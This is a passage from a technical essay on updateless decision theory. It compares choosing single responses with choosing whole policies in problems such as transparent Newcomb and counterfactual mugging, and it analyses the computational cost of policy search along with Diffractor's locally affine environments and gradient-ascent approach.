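| Single responses, by the prior | Cooperates | Depends on what it expects of itself |
| Complete maps, by the prior | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Choosing complete maps doesn't help an agent that has already updated on its role. The guard would pick the map on which guards defect and inmates cooperate, since that gives it a payoff of 6. The inmate would pick the reverse, which gives it 5, so both would defect.

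The commenter Menotim replied to the post by quoting a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares write that, in their preferred formalisation, FDT agents "iterate over *policies*", not actions. They add that this matters in some problems with several agents, but in none that their paper discusses. The post's writer accepted the point and suggested adding a policy node that determines every individual output. The node's possible values would be all the combinations of outputs, which the agent would score by the prior. This is UDT1.1's search drawn as a graph, and it leads to cooperation under both sets of payoffs. The objection therefore applies to the equation Yudkowsky and Soares published, but not to the version they prefer.

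Even the preferred version needs an account of logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent that asks how well it would do with a different decision function. If someone is predicting the agent, the agent has to imagine the predictions changing to match the new function, although the predictor is modelling the old one.

### The argument for choosing policies

Soares and Fallenstein had already argued for policies over acts in 2015, using a blackmail case. A researcher who can predict an artificial agent's behaviour has written a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. Once the researcher releases the virus, the agent can stop it only by paying $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent would pay. An agent that waits until the virus is out and then picks the better act will pay, so the researcher releases it. An agent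 that compares policies sees that a policy of refusing prevents the release.

They also argue more generally that an agent that selects policies loses nothing by having the wider choice, because it can always choose the policy of updating on what it sees and acting accordingly. An agent that always updates can't copy every policy.

This argument also applies to the two versions of updateless decision theory. UDT1.1 compares a set of maps that includes whichever one a UDT1.0 agent follows. If UDT1.1 evaluates the maps correctly, its choice can't have a lower prior expected utility than the UDT1.0 agent's map. But the blackmail case doesn't distinguish the two versions. Only the response to "the virus is out" matters there, so a UDT1.0 agent that knows the researcher can predict it also refuses.

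### What counts as a policy

Soares and Fallenstein thought that policy selection was not enough for an agent that considers only the causal effects of its choice. In a second blackmail case, the researcher works from a stolen copy of the agent's original source code. Soares and Fallenstein argued that a causal agent would regard the copy's behaviour as outside its control, and so would still pay.

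Barnett disagrees in a philosophy thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, and defends policy-based causal decision theory, in which the agent considers the causal effects of having a given policy. The policy is the earliest physical object that implements the agent's decision procedure. For an AI, this is the original source code, which causes both the agent's behaviour and the stolen copy's, so the agent refuses to pay. But under this approach, twins whose designers independently wrote the same algorithm are not causally linked. Barnett accepts that such twins face a different problem from twins built from one design, and that the right act may differ too.

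Barnett answers several objections to choosing policies. One is that an agent controls only its acts. Barnett replies that a policy is just a collection of choices, one for each decision problem, so anyone who can make those choices is choosing a policy. Another objection is that the theory changes the subject from what to do to what kind of agent to be. Barnett replies that the theory still recommends an act and differs only in how it evaluates that act.

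A harder objection concerns an agent that may not have followed the best policy in the past. Barnett gives the example of a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to you. Anyone who preregistered last year gets $100 off, but you can't remember whether you did. If you think you did with probability p, signing up is worth

50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50

dollars, so you should sign up only if p is at least 1/2. Yet the best complete plan was to preregister and then sign up, for a gain of $50. If you simply carried out your part of that plan, you would sign up even at p = 0.1, at an average loss of $40.

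Barnett avoids this by treating two policies as different only if they differ in the present act. The only two policies are then "sign up" and "don't sign up", and the probability of preregistration stays at p. Barnett adds that if you are unsure whether you preregistered, you are treating that act as independent of the policy you now control. An agent that knew it had chosen both acts together would not be unsure.

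With this restriction, there are only as many policies as there are acts. Barnett counts what the agent has observed as part of the decision problem, so in Dai's game the copy that sees the number 1 chooses between "return A on 1" and "return B on 1". That copy still needs a belief about what the other copy does when it sees 2. A theory can therefore be called policy-based and still choose responses one at a time, as UDT1.0 does.

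Choosing a policy also does not settle whether to update. In counterfactual mugging, Barnett's agent refuses to pay if it evaluates its policy with the coin's result fixed, and pays if it treats the coin as still random. Barnett chooses to pay, but admits to having no compelling argument from this case alone. The support for paying comes from cases in which someone needs to make a believable promise. For example, a driver stranded in the desert offers a stranger a reward for a lift home. If the driver will update on having arrived safely, they will see no reason to pay, and a stranger who can tell this will leave them there.

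### Two transparent boxes

Transparent Newcomb, a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, has the same structure as the promise to the stranger. Box A holds $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in Box B if it predicted that you would take only B on seeing both boxes full, and otherwise left B empty. You can see that both boxes are full. Should you take both, or only B?

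Causal and evidential agents take both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An FDT agent uses the prior. In their calculation, Yudkowsky and Soares hold the agent's response to an *empty* box B fixed, with a probability q that it would take both boxes in that case. Then

EU(leave A) = 990,000 + 10q and EU(take both) = 10,010 + 990q.

Leaving A is better by at least $979,010 whatever q is, so the agent leaves it. The value of q should be 1, because an agent facing an empty B should at least take the $1,000.

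UDT1.1 compares four maps and reaches the same answer. The best map leaves A if B is full and takes both boxes if B is empty, for an expected $990,010. An agent that chooses single responses also finds this map, because each of its two responses is better regardless of the other. Transparent Newcomb therefore distinguishes agents that update from agents that don't, but UDT1.0 and UDT1.1 act the same way in it.

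Abram Demski's essay *Coherent Care* describes a variant of the transparent Newcomb problem in which Omega looks at both cases and fills the large box, B, only for someone who would leave the small box, A, whether B was full or empty. Suppose that A holds $1,000, a full B holds $1,000,000, and Omega is always right. An agent that leaves A in both cases gets $1,000,000. But suppose a UDT1.0 agent, on the fixed-responses reading, is more than 99.9% sure that it would take both boxes if B were full. When it sees that B is empty, it takes the $1,000, because leaving A seems to offer less than a 0.1% chance of the $1,000,000. If it is certain that it would take A when B is empty, it also has nothing to gain by leaving A when B is full. Taking both boxes in both cases is then stable, and the agent gets $1,000.

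### One question or two

Some philosophers see no conflict in the original problem. They hold that causal and evidential decision theory are about which act is best, while updateless decision theory is about which policy is best, so their answers can differ without contradiction. On this view, taking both boxes is the best act for someone looking at two full boxes, even though leaving A is part of the best policy. Demski attributes this position to Daniel Herrmann, based on conversation, and finds a similar one in Cole Wyeth's distinction between action theory and policy theory.

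He also finds it in MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), which suggests applying causal decision theory to acts, characters and rules alike. Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma may then be the right act, even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, for example because other people can tell what sort of person you are. A related proposal, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), keeps the recommendations of the theory it reframes but explains them by something like cooperation with one's past self, which it places outside decision theory.

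MacAskill's main reason for keeping acts separate from policies is a case in which the best policy looks terrible. You must take one of two boxes. Taking Right costs $100, and Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected you to take Right, and she left a note saying so. An FDT agent takes Left, since agents who would do so save $100 and almost never find a bomb. MacAskill thinks that when you know exactly what each act will lead to, you should take the better one. Demski replied that the story itself implies that other outcomes were possible, so an agent's score should include them, weighted by their probabilities.

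MacAskill also objected to evaluating choices by the prior at all. Suppose you used to think that you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have tasted both and now prefer hummus. Judged by the prior, avocado seems the better choice. Demski answered that the prior must be used to evaluate responses to information, and choosing hummus after finding that you like it has the higher prior expected utility. Both UDT1.0 and UDT1.1 agents can work this out, for the same reason that Dai's AI could learn from the urn without updating.

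In *Coherent Care*, Demski denies that the two sides are answering different questions. He distinguishes a decision-point, a state of belief together with the available acts, from a decision problem, which takes in a whole decision procedure and determines what happens. A decision problem can use the procedure at several decision-points. In Transparent Newcomb, Omega uses it to decide whether to fill the large box, and then the agent uses it to choose. Someone designing an agent can put different procedures into the problem and compare their average winnings, and those that leave the small box behind win more. Demski argues that if this is the right test of a decision theory, an act that scores badly on it can't be excused as the answer to another question.

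It would be unfair to test a procedure on false information, so Demski requires the agent's beliefs at each decision-point to match the true probabilities given its observation. He also considers requiring them to match the situations in which someone actually consults the agent. Under this second condition, an agent that sees a full box would have to allow that it might exist only in Omega's imagination, which gives an agent that updates enough information to find the right answer too. Demski prefers the first condition because it seems more general, but he grants that the two may be equally expressive.

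His other argument is that an agent's decisions normally share a purpose, as the parts of an animal do, so good advice shouldn't set one decision against another. For example, an agent that wants to leave the small box when Omega makes its prediction but wants to take it a moment later is working against itself.

Demski concedes that updateless decision theory has a drawback here. The decision problem gives the agent its current beliefs and available acts, but not the prior by which to judge its policy, so the agent must supply its own. In an example from Barnett's thesis, a psychologist keeps tossing a coin until it lands tails, and only then offers the deal from counterfactual mugging. You again see tails and are asked for money, but this time you could never have won, so you should refuse. A causal or evidential agent refuses in both cases without needing to know what might have happened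 instead, but an updateless agent needs a prior that distinguishes the two cases. Demski thinks this drawback is minor for agents that already have a prior, but serious if an agent's basic concepts change over time.

Most of this debate is about whether to update, and neither UDT1.0 nor UDT1.1 does. Both evaluate choices using the prior, so both need one. But one could also say that they answer different questions. For UDT1.0, the question is which response is best given the agent's other responses, and for UDT1.1 it is which set of responses is best. For example, asking for $10 on heads in the coin game is the best response for an agent that will ask for $10 on tails.

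Demski's idea that an agent shouldn't work against itself gives a reason to prefer the best set. He suggests that an agent's decisions conflict if another way of deciding would be better at one or more decision-points and worse at none, judged by the agent's preferences at each point. Asking for $20 whether the coin lands heads or tails pays $10 more in either case, so the $10 policy fails this test even for an agent that has updated on the coin. Transparent Newcomb is less clear-cut, because an agent that sees two full boxes and has updated on them would lose $1,000 by leaving box A.

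*Two Types of Updatelessness* describes cases in which the gain goes to other possible selves, whom the agent no longer believes in when it decides. Whether this counts as a gain depends entirely on the prior. Counterfactual mugging is one such case, because only an agent whose coin landed the other way collects the prize. In the coin game, by contrast, the agent that has seen heads gets the extra $10 itself.

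## Counting the policies on a tree of observations

Dai's two-copy problem, the coin game and Transparent Newcomb each have four complete maps, so UDT1.1 can easily compare them all. An agent that acts many times and remembers what it has seen has far more maps to compare. The forum writer Diffractor set out a model for counting them in a 2024 series of posts on UDT1.01, a variant of updateless decision theory meant to require less computation.

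### The model

The agent has a finite set O of possible observations and a finite set A of possible actions. It acts, receives an observation, acts again, and continues until it has received n observations. Its observation histories form a tree that starts at the empty history and splits into |O| branches at every step, one for each possible observation.

A policy π assigns an action π(h) to every history h with fewer than n observations. The run ends after n observations, and a utility function U gives the complete history a value between 0 and 1. Actions affect utility only through the observations they lead to. If the agent cares about its money, for instance, the last observation can be its bank balance.

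The environment is a function that takes the current history and the agent's *entire policy*, and returns a probability for each possible next observation. It can therefore fill a box based on what the agent would do later, or would have done after an observation that never came. The model does not specify how the environment gets this information.

To find the probability of a complete history under π, multiply the probabilities of its n observations. The policy's expected utility is then

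EU(π) = Σ_h P_π(h) · U(h),

where the sum runs over all complete histories, and UDT1.1 picks the π for which it is highest. The coin game fits the model with n = 2. The first observation is the side of the coin and the second is the payment, which depends on what π assigns to heads and to tails.

The agent responds to its whole history, not just its latest observation, because the inputs in Dai's theory include all the agent's memories. An agent that saw only the latest observation would need one response for each possible observation and one for the start, however long the run lasted.

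### From histories to policies

There is one empty history, there are |O| histories of length one, |O|² of length two, and so on up to length n − 1. The number of places where the agent needs a response is

N = 1 + |O| + |O|² + … + |O|ⁿ⁻¹ = (|O|ⁿ − 1) / (|O| − 1).

The agent can pick any of |A| actions at each of them, so there are |A|^N deterministic policies. Diffractor rounds N to |O|ⁿ and puts the running time of a brute-force search at about

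|A|^(|O|ⁿ) · T(n),

where T(n) is the time it takes to evaluate one policy. This growth is double-exponential, because n appears in the exponent of an exponent. With two actions and two observations, the exact counts are as follows.

| Steps | Histories that need a response | Policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

A multi-step policy consists of a first action and, for each possible first observation, a separate policy for the remaining steps. With two actions and two observations, adding a step therefore squares the number of policies and doubles the result. A computer that evaluated a billion policies a second would take about two seconds to check every five-step policy and about 290 years to check every six-step policy.

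Adding possible observations increases the number of policies more than adding possible actions does. In the five-step problem, a third action raises the count to about 6 × 10¹⁴, while a third observation raises it to about 3 × 10³⁶. Evaluating a single policy takes little computation by comparison. In the ten-step problem, a direct evaluation adds up 1,024 complete histories.

These figures count only deterministic policies. An agent that can randomise has infinitely many policies and has to search over probabilities at each of the N histories.

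### Building the best policy history by history

The best policy is not always hard to find, even when the number of policies is huge. Suppose the environment reacts only to actions the agent has actually taken, the agent remembers everything, and its observations report its past actions, so that each history includes them. The agent can then find the best policy by working backwards from the end of the tree.

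It begins with the histories where it has one action left, scores each action by the expected utility that follows, and records the best. It then moves back a step and uses the values it has just recorded. If V(h) is the best expected utility available from h onwards, and ho is the history h followed by the observation o, then

V(h) = the highest value, over actions a, of Σ_o P(o | h, a) · V(ho),

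and V of a complete history is simply its utility.

In the three-step problem, the agent starts with the four histories of length two, then moves to the two of length one, and then to the empty history. It scores two actions at each, so it makes 14 evaluations without comparing the 128 policies. In the ten-step problem, it makes 2,046. In general, it makes about |A| · |O|ⁿ evaluations, which is still exponential in the number of steps but much smaller than the number of policies. A thirty-step problem takes about 2.1 billion evaluations, roughly the number of policies a brute-force search has to check in a five-step problem.

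If the observations don't show past actions, the agent can record them itself. It then needs an entry for every sequence of observations and actions. In the ten-step problem, that means 349,525 entries and about 700,000 evaluations.

This works because of how expected utility divides at a history. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the fourth post in Diffractor's series, describes the division while explaining how an agent can update without coming to disagree with its earlier self. For any history h,

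EU(π) = P(h) · E(U | h) + P(not h) · E(U | not h).

In an environment that reacts only to actions taken, what the agent does from h onwards cannot change the probability of reaching h or the expected utility of the runs that never reach h. The agent can therefore find the best continuation from h by maximising E(U | h) before it has decided anything about the rest of the tree.

Forgetting leaves an agent with fewer policies, but it may also prevent the agent from building the best one piece by piece. The absent-minded driver, for example, gives the same response at both exits, so he can't settle the second exit first and then choose separately at the first.

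### When responses depend on one another

Once the environment can react to the whole policy, the agent's response at h can affect the other parts of the formula. In Transparent Newcomb, how the agent would respond to a full box changes the probability that it sees one. In counterfactual mugging, the response to Omega's request changes what the agent gets in the runs where Omega never asks. Working backwards misses both effects because it scores only what comes after the response.

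But neither problem requires the agent to search through complete policies, because UDT1.0 solves both by choosing one response at a time. Prediction alone isn't why the search takes so much computation.

In the coin game, the agent can't fill in the first entry, because it has no value to record for heads until it has chosen its response to tails, and vice versa.

A predictor can make the payoff depend jointly on many more responses. If Omega considers four situations with two possible actions in each, it can assign any payoff to each of the 16 combinations. If the payoff were a sum of four parts, each depending on one response, eight numbers would describe it and the agent could choose the four responses separately. Without such a restriction, the agent can't infer anything about the 16th payoff from the other 15. For the 31 histories of the five-step problem, describing the payoffs takes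 62 numbers with the restriction and 2.1 billion without it.

Responses can also be linked without a predictor. In infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy, an agent rates each policy by how well it does in whichever of a set of environments is worst for it. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* points out that which environment is worst can depend on the whole policy, even if each environment reacts only to the agent's actions.

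For example, suppose an agent sees how a fair coin lands and then says "left" or "right". One environment pays $10 for "left", the other pays $10 for "right", and the coin affects neither payment. A policy that gives the same answer on both sides earns nothing in one of the environments, so its rating is 0. A policy that gives different answers expects $5 in each, so its rating is 5. This is Dai's problem of the two copies again, with half the prize. (An agent that can randomise also reaches $5 by tossing a coin of its own.)

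Kosoy's rule for updating lets this agent choose well after it has seen heads, but only if it knows what it would have said on tails. If it would have said "left", the tails half of the calculation contributes $5 in the first environment and nothing in the second. Saying "left" now would bring the totals to $10 and $0, and saying "right" would bring them to $5 and $5, so the agent says "right". The rule requires the agent's policy for the histories that didn't happen, but not its policy after heads.

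### One winning policy

For any policy π*, there is an environment that gives the agent a utility of 1 if its policy is exactly π* and 0 otherwise. It can do this with the first observation alone, by showing a 1 to an agent with that policy and a 0 to any other agent. Diffractor uses environments of this kind to argue that no method can do much better than brute force on every problem in the model.

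Suppose the agent can learn a policy's score only by evaluating that policy. Every policy except the winner scores 0, and a 0 rules out only the policy just tried. In the three-step problem, an unlucky agent has to try 127 policies before it can be sure of the winner. In the ten-step problem, an agent that evaluated a trillion policies would have about one chance in 10²⁹⁶ of finding the winner.

The agent will never give most of the responses it must get right. A winning agent in the ten-step problem sees a 1 first, so it never reaches any of the 511 histories that begin with a 0. It passes through only ten of the 1,023 histories, but a wrong response at any of the others would still have made it lose.

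Improving a policy one response at a time usually fails too. In the three-step problem, seven policies differ from π* in exactly one response, and an agent with one of these can win by changing that response. The other 120 losing policies differ from π* in at least two responses, so no single change improves them, and all 120 are locally optimal with a utility of 0. On the fixed-responses reading, a UDT1.0 agent that expected to follow one of these 120 policies would have no reason to prefer either action at any history.

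The argument assumes that the agent can't read the winning policy from the environment's description. If the world program contained π* in full, an agent that could inspect the program could copy it. But the program might contain only a condition, like a large logic puzzle, that is easy to check for any given policy while a policy that meets it is hard to find. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every such puzzle much faster than trying all the possibilities.

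These environments are deliberately perverse, and an agent might reasonably give each of them very little weight. But it must give some environments more weight than others. If it thought each of the 128 policies in the three-step problem was equally likely to be the winning one, every policy would have an expected utility of 1/128, and even an unlimited search would not find one better than another. Learning theorists call results of this kind "no free lunch" theorems, because no method can outperform the others on average when every possibility counts equally.

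### The size of the environment

Writing down a general environment takes about as much work as searching for the best policy in it. A complete table needs a probability for every combination of policy, history and next observation, which makes |A|^N · N · |O| entries, again double-exponential in n. If there are only two possible observations at each step, the table can leave out half of the entries, because the probabilities for the next observation add up to one.

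| Steps | Numbers needed if only actions taken matter | Numbers needed if the whole policy may matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 14 | 896 |
| 5 | 62 | about 67 billion |
| 10 | 2,046 | about 9 × 10³¹⁰ |

For the middle column, we again assume that each history includes the agent's past actions, so the environment's next move depends only on the history and the current action.

An agent that is unsure which environment it faces needs a prior over such tables. Even if every probability had to be 0 or 1, the three-step problem would have 2⁸⁹⁶ tables, or about 5 × 10²⁶⁹. Most of them have no description much shorter than the table itself, because there are far fewer short descriptions than tables.

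Particular environments can still have short descriptions. Dai's program for counterfactual mugging takes a few lines, and so would a program that paid the agent only if it gave the same response at all 1,023 histories. The size of the table is therefore a problem for an agent that has to be ready for any environment, but not necessarily for one whose prior favours simple world programs.

Diffractor argues from the size of the table that UDT1.1 needs an enormous amount of information about how the world would respond to each policy, and needs all of it before the first step. Statements of the theory put this information into the prior, usually without explaining where it came from. UDT1.1 needs it even though an updateless agent, which never revises its prior, may seem to need less information than an agent that learns as it goes.

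### What each version has to compute

UDT1.0 compares |A| options at each history, so with two actions a ten-step run requires only 20 expected-utility scores, two at each step. But each score averages over what the agent might do at the other 1,022 histories, and there are about 4.5 × 10³⁰⁷ combinations of those responses. Scoring both actions at one history therefore involves twice that many cases, which is exactly the number of policies UDT1.1 compares.

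The agent can avoid this if its beliefs about itself are simple. If it is certain of all its other responses, it has only one case to evaluate for each action. Sometimes it needs only a rough idea of those responses, or none at all, as in the second button game. But according to LessWrong's reference entry on updateless decision theory, the agent doesn't know its own actions in all possible worlds, since the purpose of the calculation is to derive them. UDT1.0 takes little computation when something else supplies good beliefs about those actions, but when only one policy wins, those beliefs would already have to contain nearly all of the answer.

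UDT1.1 needs no beliefs about its other responses, but it has to choose all of them, including those for histories it will never reach. It can do this once and keep the resulting policy, which is much easier to store than to find. The best policy for ten steps fits into 1,023 bits, one for each history. For forty steps, it would take about 137 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, but no computer could find it by brute force.

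Reusing the policy saves little computation in a single run, where the agent would otherwise repeat the search at most n times. It saves more if the agent faces the same problem often. Reuse doesn't shorten the first search, which the agent in this model can finish before the first step, as if thinking took no time.

McAllister's definition allows a smaller search, because the set of maps it covers need not include every function from inputs to outputs. The counts above assume that the agent can't rule any out. Diffractor's later posts reduce the computation in another way, by limiting how the environment can depend on the policy.

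Checking every map is also just a simple way to specify the right one, and any faster method that finds it would work just as well. For example, an agent in the two-step coin game could notice that only matching answers pay, compare $10 with $20, and never consider the other two maps.

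## Restricting the environment to make the search smaller

The later posts of *UDT1.01* lead to an algorithm in the eighth. In them, Diffractor no longer tries to cover every possible environment or guarantee that the agent's responses on different branches of the tree will fit together. This lets the agent go back to something like UDT1.0, adjusting its responses a little at a time until no small change improves its policy.

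### Responses whose effects add up

UDT1.0 has an easy time when the effect of one response doesn't depend on the others. Suppose an agent may say "yes" or "no" at two histories, and let x and y be its probabilities of saying "yes" at each. At some third history, the probability of good news is

0.1 + 0.5x + 0.3y.

Switching from "no" to "yes" at the first history adds 0.5 to the probability of good news whatever y is, and switching at the second adds 0.3 whatever x is. If good news is all the agent wants, it can choose each response separately. If the probability were xy instead, saying "yes" at the first history would not help an agent that always said "no" at the second.

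The first formula is affine, meaning it is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each input. Diffractor calls an environment locally affine if, at every history, the probability of each possible next observation is an affine function of the agent's action probabilities at all its histories. Environments with predictors can meet this condition. In Transparent Newcomb with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, for example, the probability of seeing a full box B is 0.01 + 0.98x, where x is the probability that the agent would leave box A if it saw both boxes full.

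A locally affine environment has a much shorter description than a general one, because it no longer needs a separate entry for every policy. For each history, it needs to say how each action at each other history (or at the same one) changes the probability of each next observation. There are roughly |O|ⁿ histories to describe and |O|ⁿ histories that might affect each of them, so the description takes about

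|A| · |O|²ⁿ⁺¹

numbers. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, that is about 4.2 million. Diffractor's estimate for a general environment, |A|^(|O|ⁿ) · |O|ⁿ⁺¹, gives about 4 × 10³¹¹. Both formulas round up. An exact count for the locally affine case, leaving out numbers that follow from the others, is 1,023 × 1,024, or slightly over a million.

### Approximating other environments

In a strong locally affine environment, the formulas must give valid probabilities for every policy. The weaker definition requires only that the numbers for the possible observations add up to one, so some may be negative or greater than one.

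The weaker version is useful because it can approximate almost any environment near a known policy. The agent differentiates the environment's probabilities at a baseline policy and uses the tangent there as a linear approximation of the original function. The approximation is good for small changes to the baseline but may be very bad for large ones.

In the coin game, let x and y be the agent's probabilities of asking for $20 on heads and on tails, and suppose its two selves randomise independently. The payment is $20 with probability xy, $10 with probability (1 − x)(1 − y), and nothing otherwise. If the baseline is to ask for $10 on both sides, the tangent approximation gives $20 a probability of 0, $10 a probability of 1 − x − y, and no payment a probability of x + y. This is accurate for a small increase in x. For the policy of asking for $20 on both sides, however, it gives probabilities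 of 0, −1 and 2, so an agent that relied on it would never find that this better policy pays $20.

### How far a response reaches

In a locally affine environment, the effect of a response at one history on what happens at another does not depend on the rest of the policy. Diffractor calls the size of this effect an influence measure. It is easiest to define with two actions and two observations, each labelled 0 and 1. For histories b and b′, the signed influence of b′ on b is the change in the probability of observing 1 after b when the agent switches from action 0 to action 1 at b′. The influence measure, m_b(b′), is the absolute value of that change. If m_b(b′) is 0.03, switching actions at b′ changes the probability by three percentage points.

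This gives a way to study the common worry that an updateless agent, which chooses its policy at the start when it knows least, may be permanently stuck with a bad choice. We can ask how often the agent will meet a situation where the supposed effect on the start outweighs what it could achieve now.

Diffractor's rule of thumb compares μ(b′), the probability of reaching b′ under some baseline, with the influence of b′ on the first observation. If the probability is much larger, the agent at b′ will usually act mainly to make things go well from there. If the influence is much larger, the agent will usually act for its effect on the first observation.

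The rule compares the largest possible effects, so it can be wrong when the actual stakes are very unequal. In Transparent Newcomb, an agent that leaves box A sees a full box B with probability 0.99, and its response there has an influence of 0.98 on whether the box is full, so the rule slightly favours the present. But taking box A would gain the agent at most $1,000 now and cost it about $980,000 on average by changing the prediction.

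Under strong local affineness, the total influence on any one history is at most one. This total equals the difference between the history's highest and lowest probabilities across all policies, and two probabilities can't differ by more than one.

This also limits how often the agent should expect to defer to its starting point. Under Diffractor's rule, it defers only at histories whose influence on the start exceeds their probability. The influences add up to at most one, so the probabilities of those histories do too. Their sum is the expected number of times the agent will reach such a history, so the expected number of deferrals is at most one, however long the agent runs.

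That is an average under the agent's own beliefs, and an unlikely run can go much worse. Suppose each observation is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only histories made up entirely of 1s influence the start. Let the history of i ones have an influence of ⅓ · (⅔)ⁱ. These influences add up to one, but from the fourth observation on, each exceeds its history's probability, (½)ⁱ. An agent that keeps seeing 1s will therefore keep deferring to its starting point, even though the expected number of deferrals was only 1/8.

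To rule this out, Diffractor suggests a condition on the long run. Write hᵢ for the first i observations of an infinite history. For every such history and every early history b, the average

(1/n) · Σ_{i ≤ n} m_b(hᵢ) / μ(hᵢ)

should approach zero as n grows. The agent would then defer to its early commitments in a smaller and smaller share of its decisions. This condition allows the total influence to be infinite, so in that respect it is less strict than strong local affineness. Diffractor also considers requiring it only with probability one, or requiring the average to fall quickly enough.

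### The trap of a single winning policy

The limit on total influence also excludes environments that reward only one exact policy. If such an environment has enough weight in an agent's prior, the agent may follow the prescribed policy forever. No observation will change this, because the agent can always suppose that it is in a hypothetical situation and that deviating from the policy would ruin the outcome at the start.

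In the three-step problem, changing the winning policy at any one of the seven histories lowers the probability of winning from one to zero. Near this policy, each history therefore has an influence of one on the first observation, for a total of seven. For a policy that differs at all seven histories, the tangent gives a winning probability of 1 − 7 = −6, so the problem is not a strong locally affine environment.

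The weaker definition allows the trap again because it accepts the tangent, which has negative probabilities. An agent that uses tangents to handle arbitrary environments gets the shorter description but loses the protection against permanent bad commitments. It would need a separate limit on total influence, which Diffractor proposes as a fairness condition.

### When probabilities add up and utilities don't

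Even strong local affineness does not make UDT1.0 optimal. The probability of a complete history is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If each of these is affine, the product can still contain terms like xy or x², so expected utility over n steps can be a polynomial of degree n.

Diffractor's example is the Surprise Game. The agent can take a safe reward worth 0.5 or fight a monster for resources. It gets 1 if it catches the monster unprepared and 0 if the monster is ready. The monster is ready with the same probability p that the agent chooses to fight, so

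EU(p) = 0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

The probability of each observation is affine in p, but the expected utility is not. It is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16.

With more histories, the products can combine different responses. The coin game becomes locally affine, even by the strong definition, if, after the agent answers, the experimenter reveals what the simulated self said and then pays. The probability of each observation now depends on a single response. But the probability of receiving $20 is still xy, so the agent faces the same coordination problem.

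Diffractor therefore settles for gradient ascent. The agent starts with a guess about its whole policy. At each history, it calculates how expected utility would change if it took each action slightly more often, then shifts its guess towards the actions that would raise it. It repeats this from the new policy. In the Surprise Game, the slope at p is 0.5 − 2p, so the agent raises p when it is below 1/4 and lowers it when it is above.

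In a ten-step locally affine environment, computing the expected utility of one policy takes roughly a million multiplications, and computing the slopes for all 1,023 histories takes only a few times as much work. An ordinary computer can repeat these calculations many times.

A cruder version needs no random numbers. The agent calculates the slope once, from its current beliefs about its policy, and takes the action the slope favours most. It fights the monster if it thinks its probability of fighting is below 1/4 and plays safe if it thinks it is above 1/4. Any settled belief on either side of 1/4 would therefore turn out to be wrong. If the agent's beliefs about itself are good enough, they should hover around 1/4, and over many similar decisions it should fight about a quarter of the time.

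This works only if the monster can't predict the individual decisions better than the agent can. A monster that knew exactly when the agent would fight would always be ready. The agent would then average 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, less than the 0.5 it could get by never fighting.

### Coordination games that gradient ascent can lose

In the coin game, the result of gradient ascent depends on the agent's starting policy. Let x and y again be its probabilities of asking for $20 on heads and on tails. Raising x helps only if y is above 1/3, and raising y helps only if x is above 1/3.

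The following table gives the outcomes for an agent that adjusts all its responses together in very small steps.

| Game | Starting policy | Final payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin game | x + y above 2/3 | $20 |
| Coin game | x + y below 2/3 | $10 |
| Dai's two copies | Different probabilities of A on 1 and on 2 | $10 each |
| Dai's two copies | The same probability of A on both | $5 each |
| Slepnev's second button game | Any | $500 each |

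In Dai's problem, any difference between the two probabilities in the starting policy grows, however small it is. If one copy is slightly more likely to return A, the other does better by returning B more often, which gives the first copy a stronger reason to return A. If the probabilities start out equal, both move to one half and stay there. The crude version does worse in that case, because both copies calculate the same slope and choose the same letter, so they get nothing.

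The second button game causes no trouble because obeying an instruction more often always helps. The coin game remains the clearest failure.

Diffractor expects gradient ascent to do well in practice because the space of policies has so many dimensions. Neural network training also searches a huge space with no guarantee of finding the best point, and it usually gets good results. Extra dimensions help if some of them offer a way out of a poor policy, but they may not. An agent that plays 500 unrelated coin games has 1,000 probabilities to adjust, yet if it starts by asking for $10 in every game, gradient ascent will leave it doing so in all of them. In the games that Emmons and colleagues generated at random, single attempts to find a solution often stopped at an inferior one, which is also some reason for caution.

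### Kosoy's update

The locally affine description still records how every history affects every other. Diffractor found a way to shorten it further using Kosoy's update rule.

When Kosoy's agent observes a history h, it updates each of its possible environments e in the usual way to predict what happens from h onwards. But it also keeps two numbers for each environment:

- λ, the probability of reaching h in that environment
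- β, the probability of *not* reaching h multiplied by the expected utility in that case.

It then chooses the continuation for which the lowest value of

λ · E_e(U | h) + β

is as high as possible. For each environment, this sum is just the expected utility of the whole policy from the start. The agent therefore ranks its continuations exactly as it would have ranked them before the observation. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule in 1993, in a different formalism.

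To see why the agent needs both numbers, suppose that it sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it gets 0.5 on tails whatever it says, but on heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails can only help, so the agent plans to do that. It still has to decide what to say on heads.

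| Response to heads | Expected utility in the first environment | Expected utility in the second environment | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, "tails" is the better response to heads. If the agent discarded the other side of the coin after seeing heads, each response would earn 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either. Under Kosoy's rule, λ is 1/2 in both environments, while β is 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Adding these to what each response earns on heads gives the figures in the table, so the agent still says "tails".

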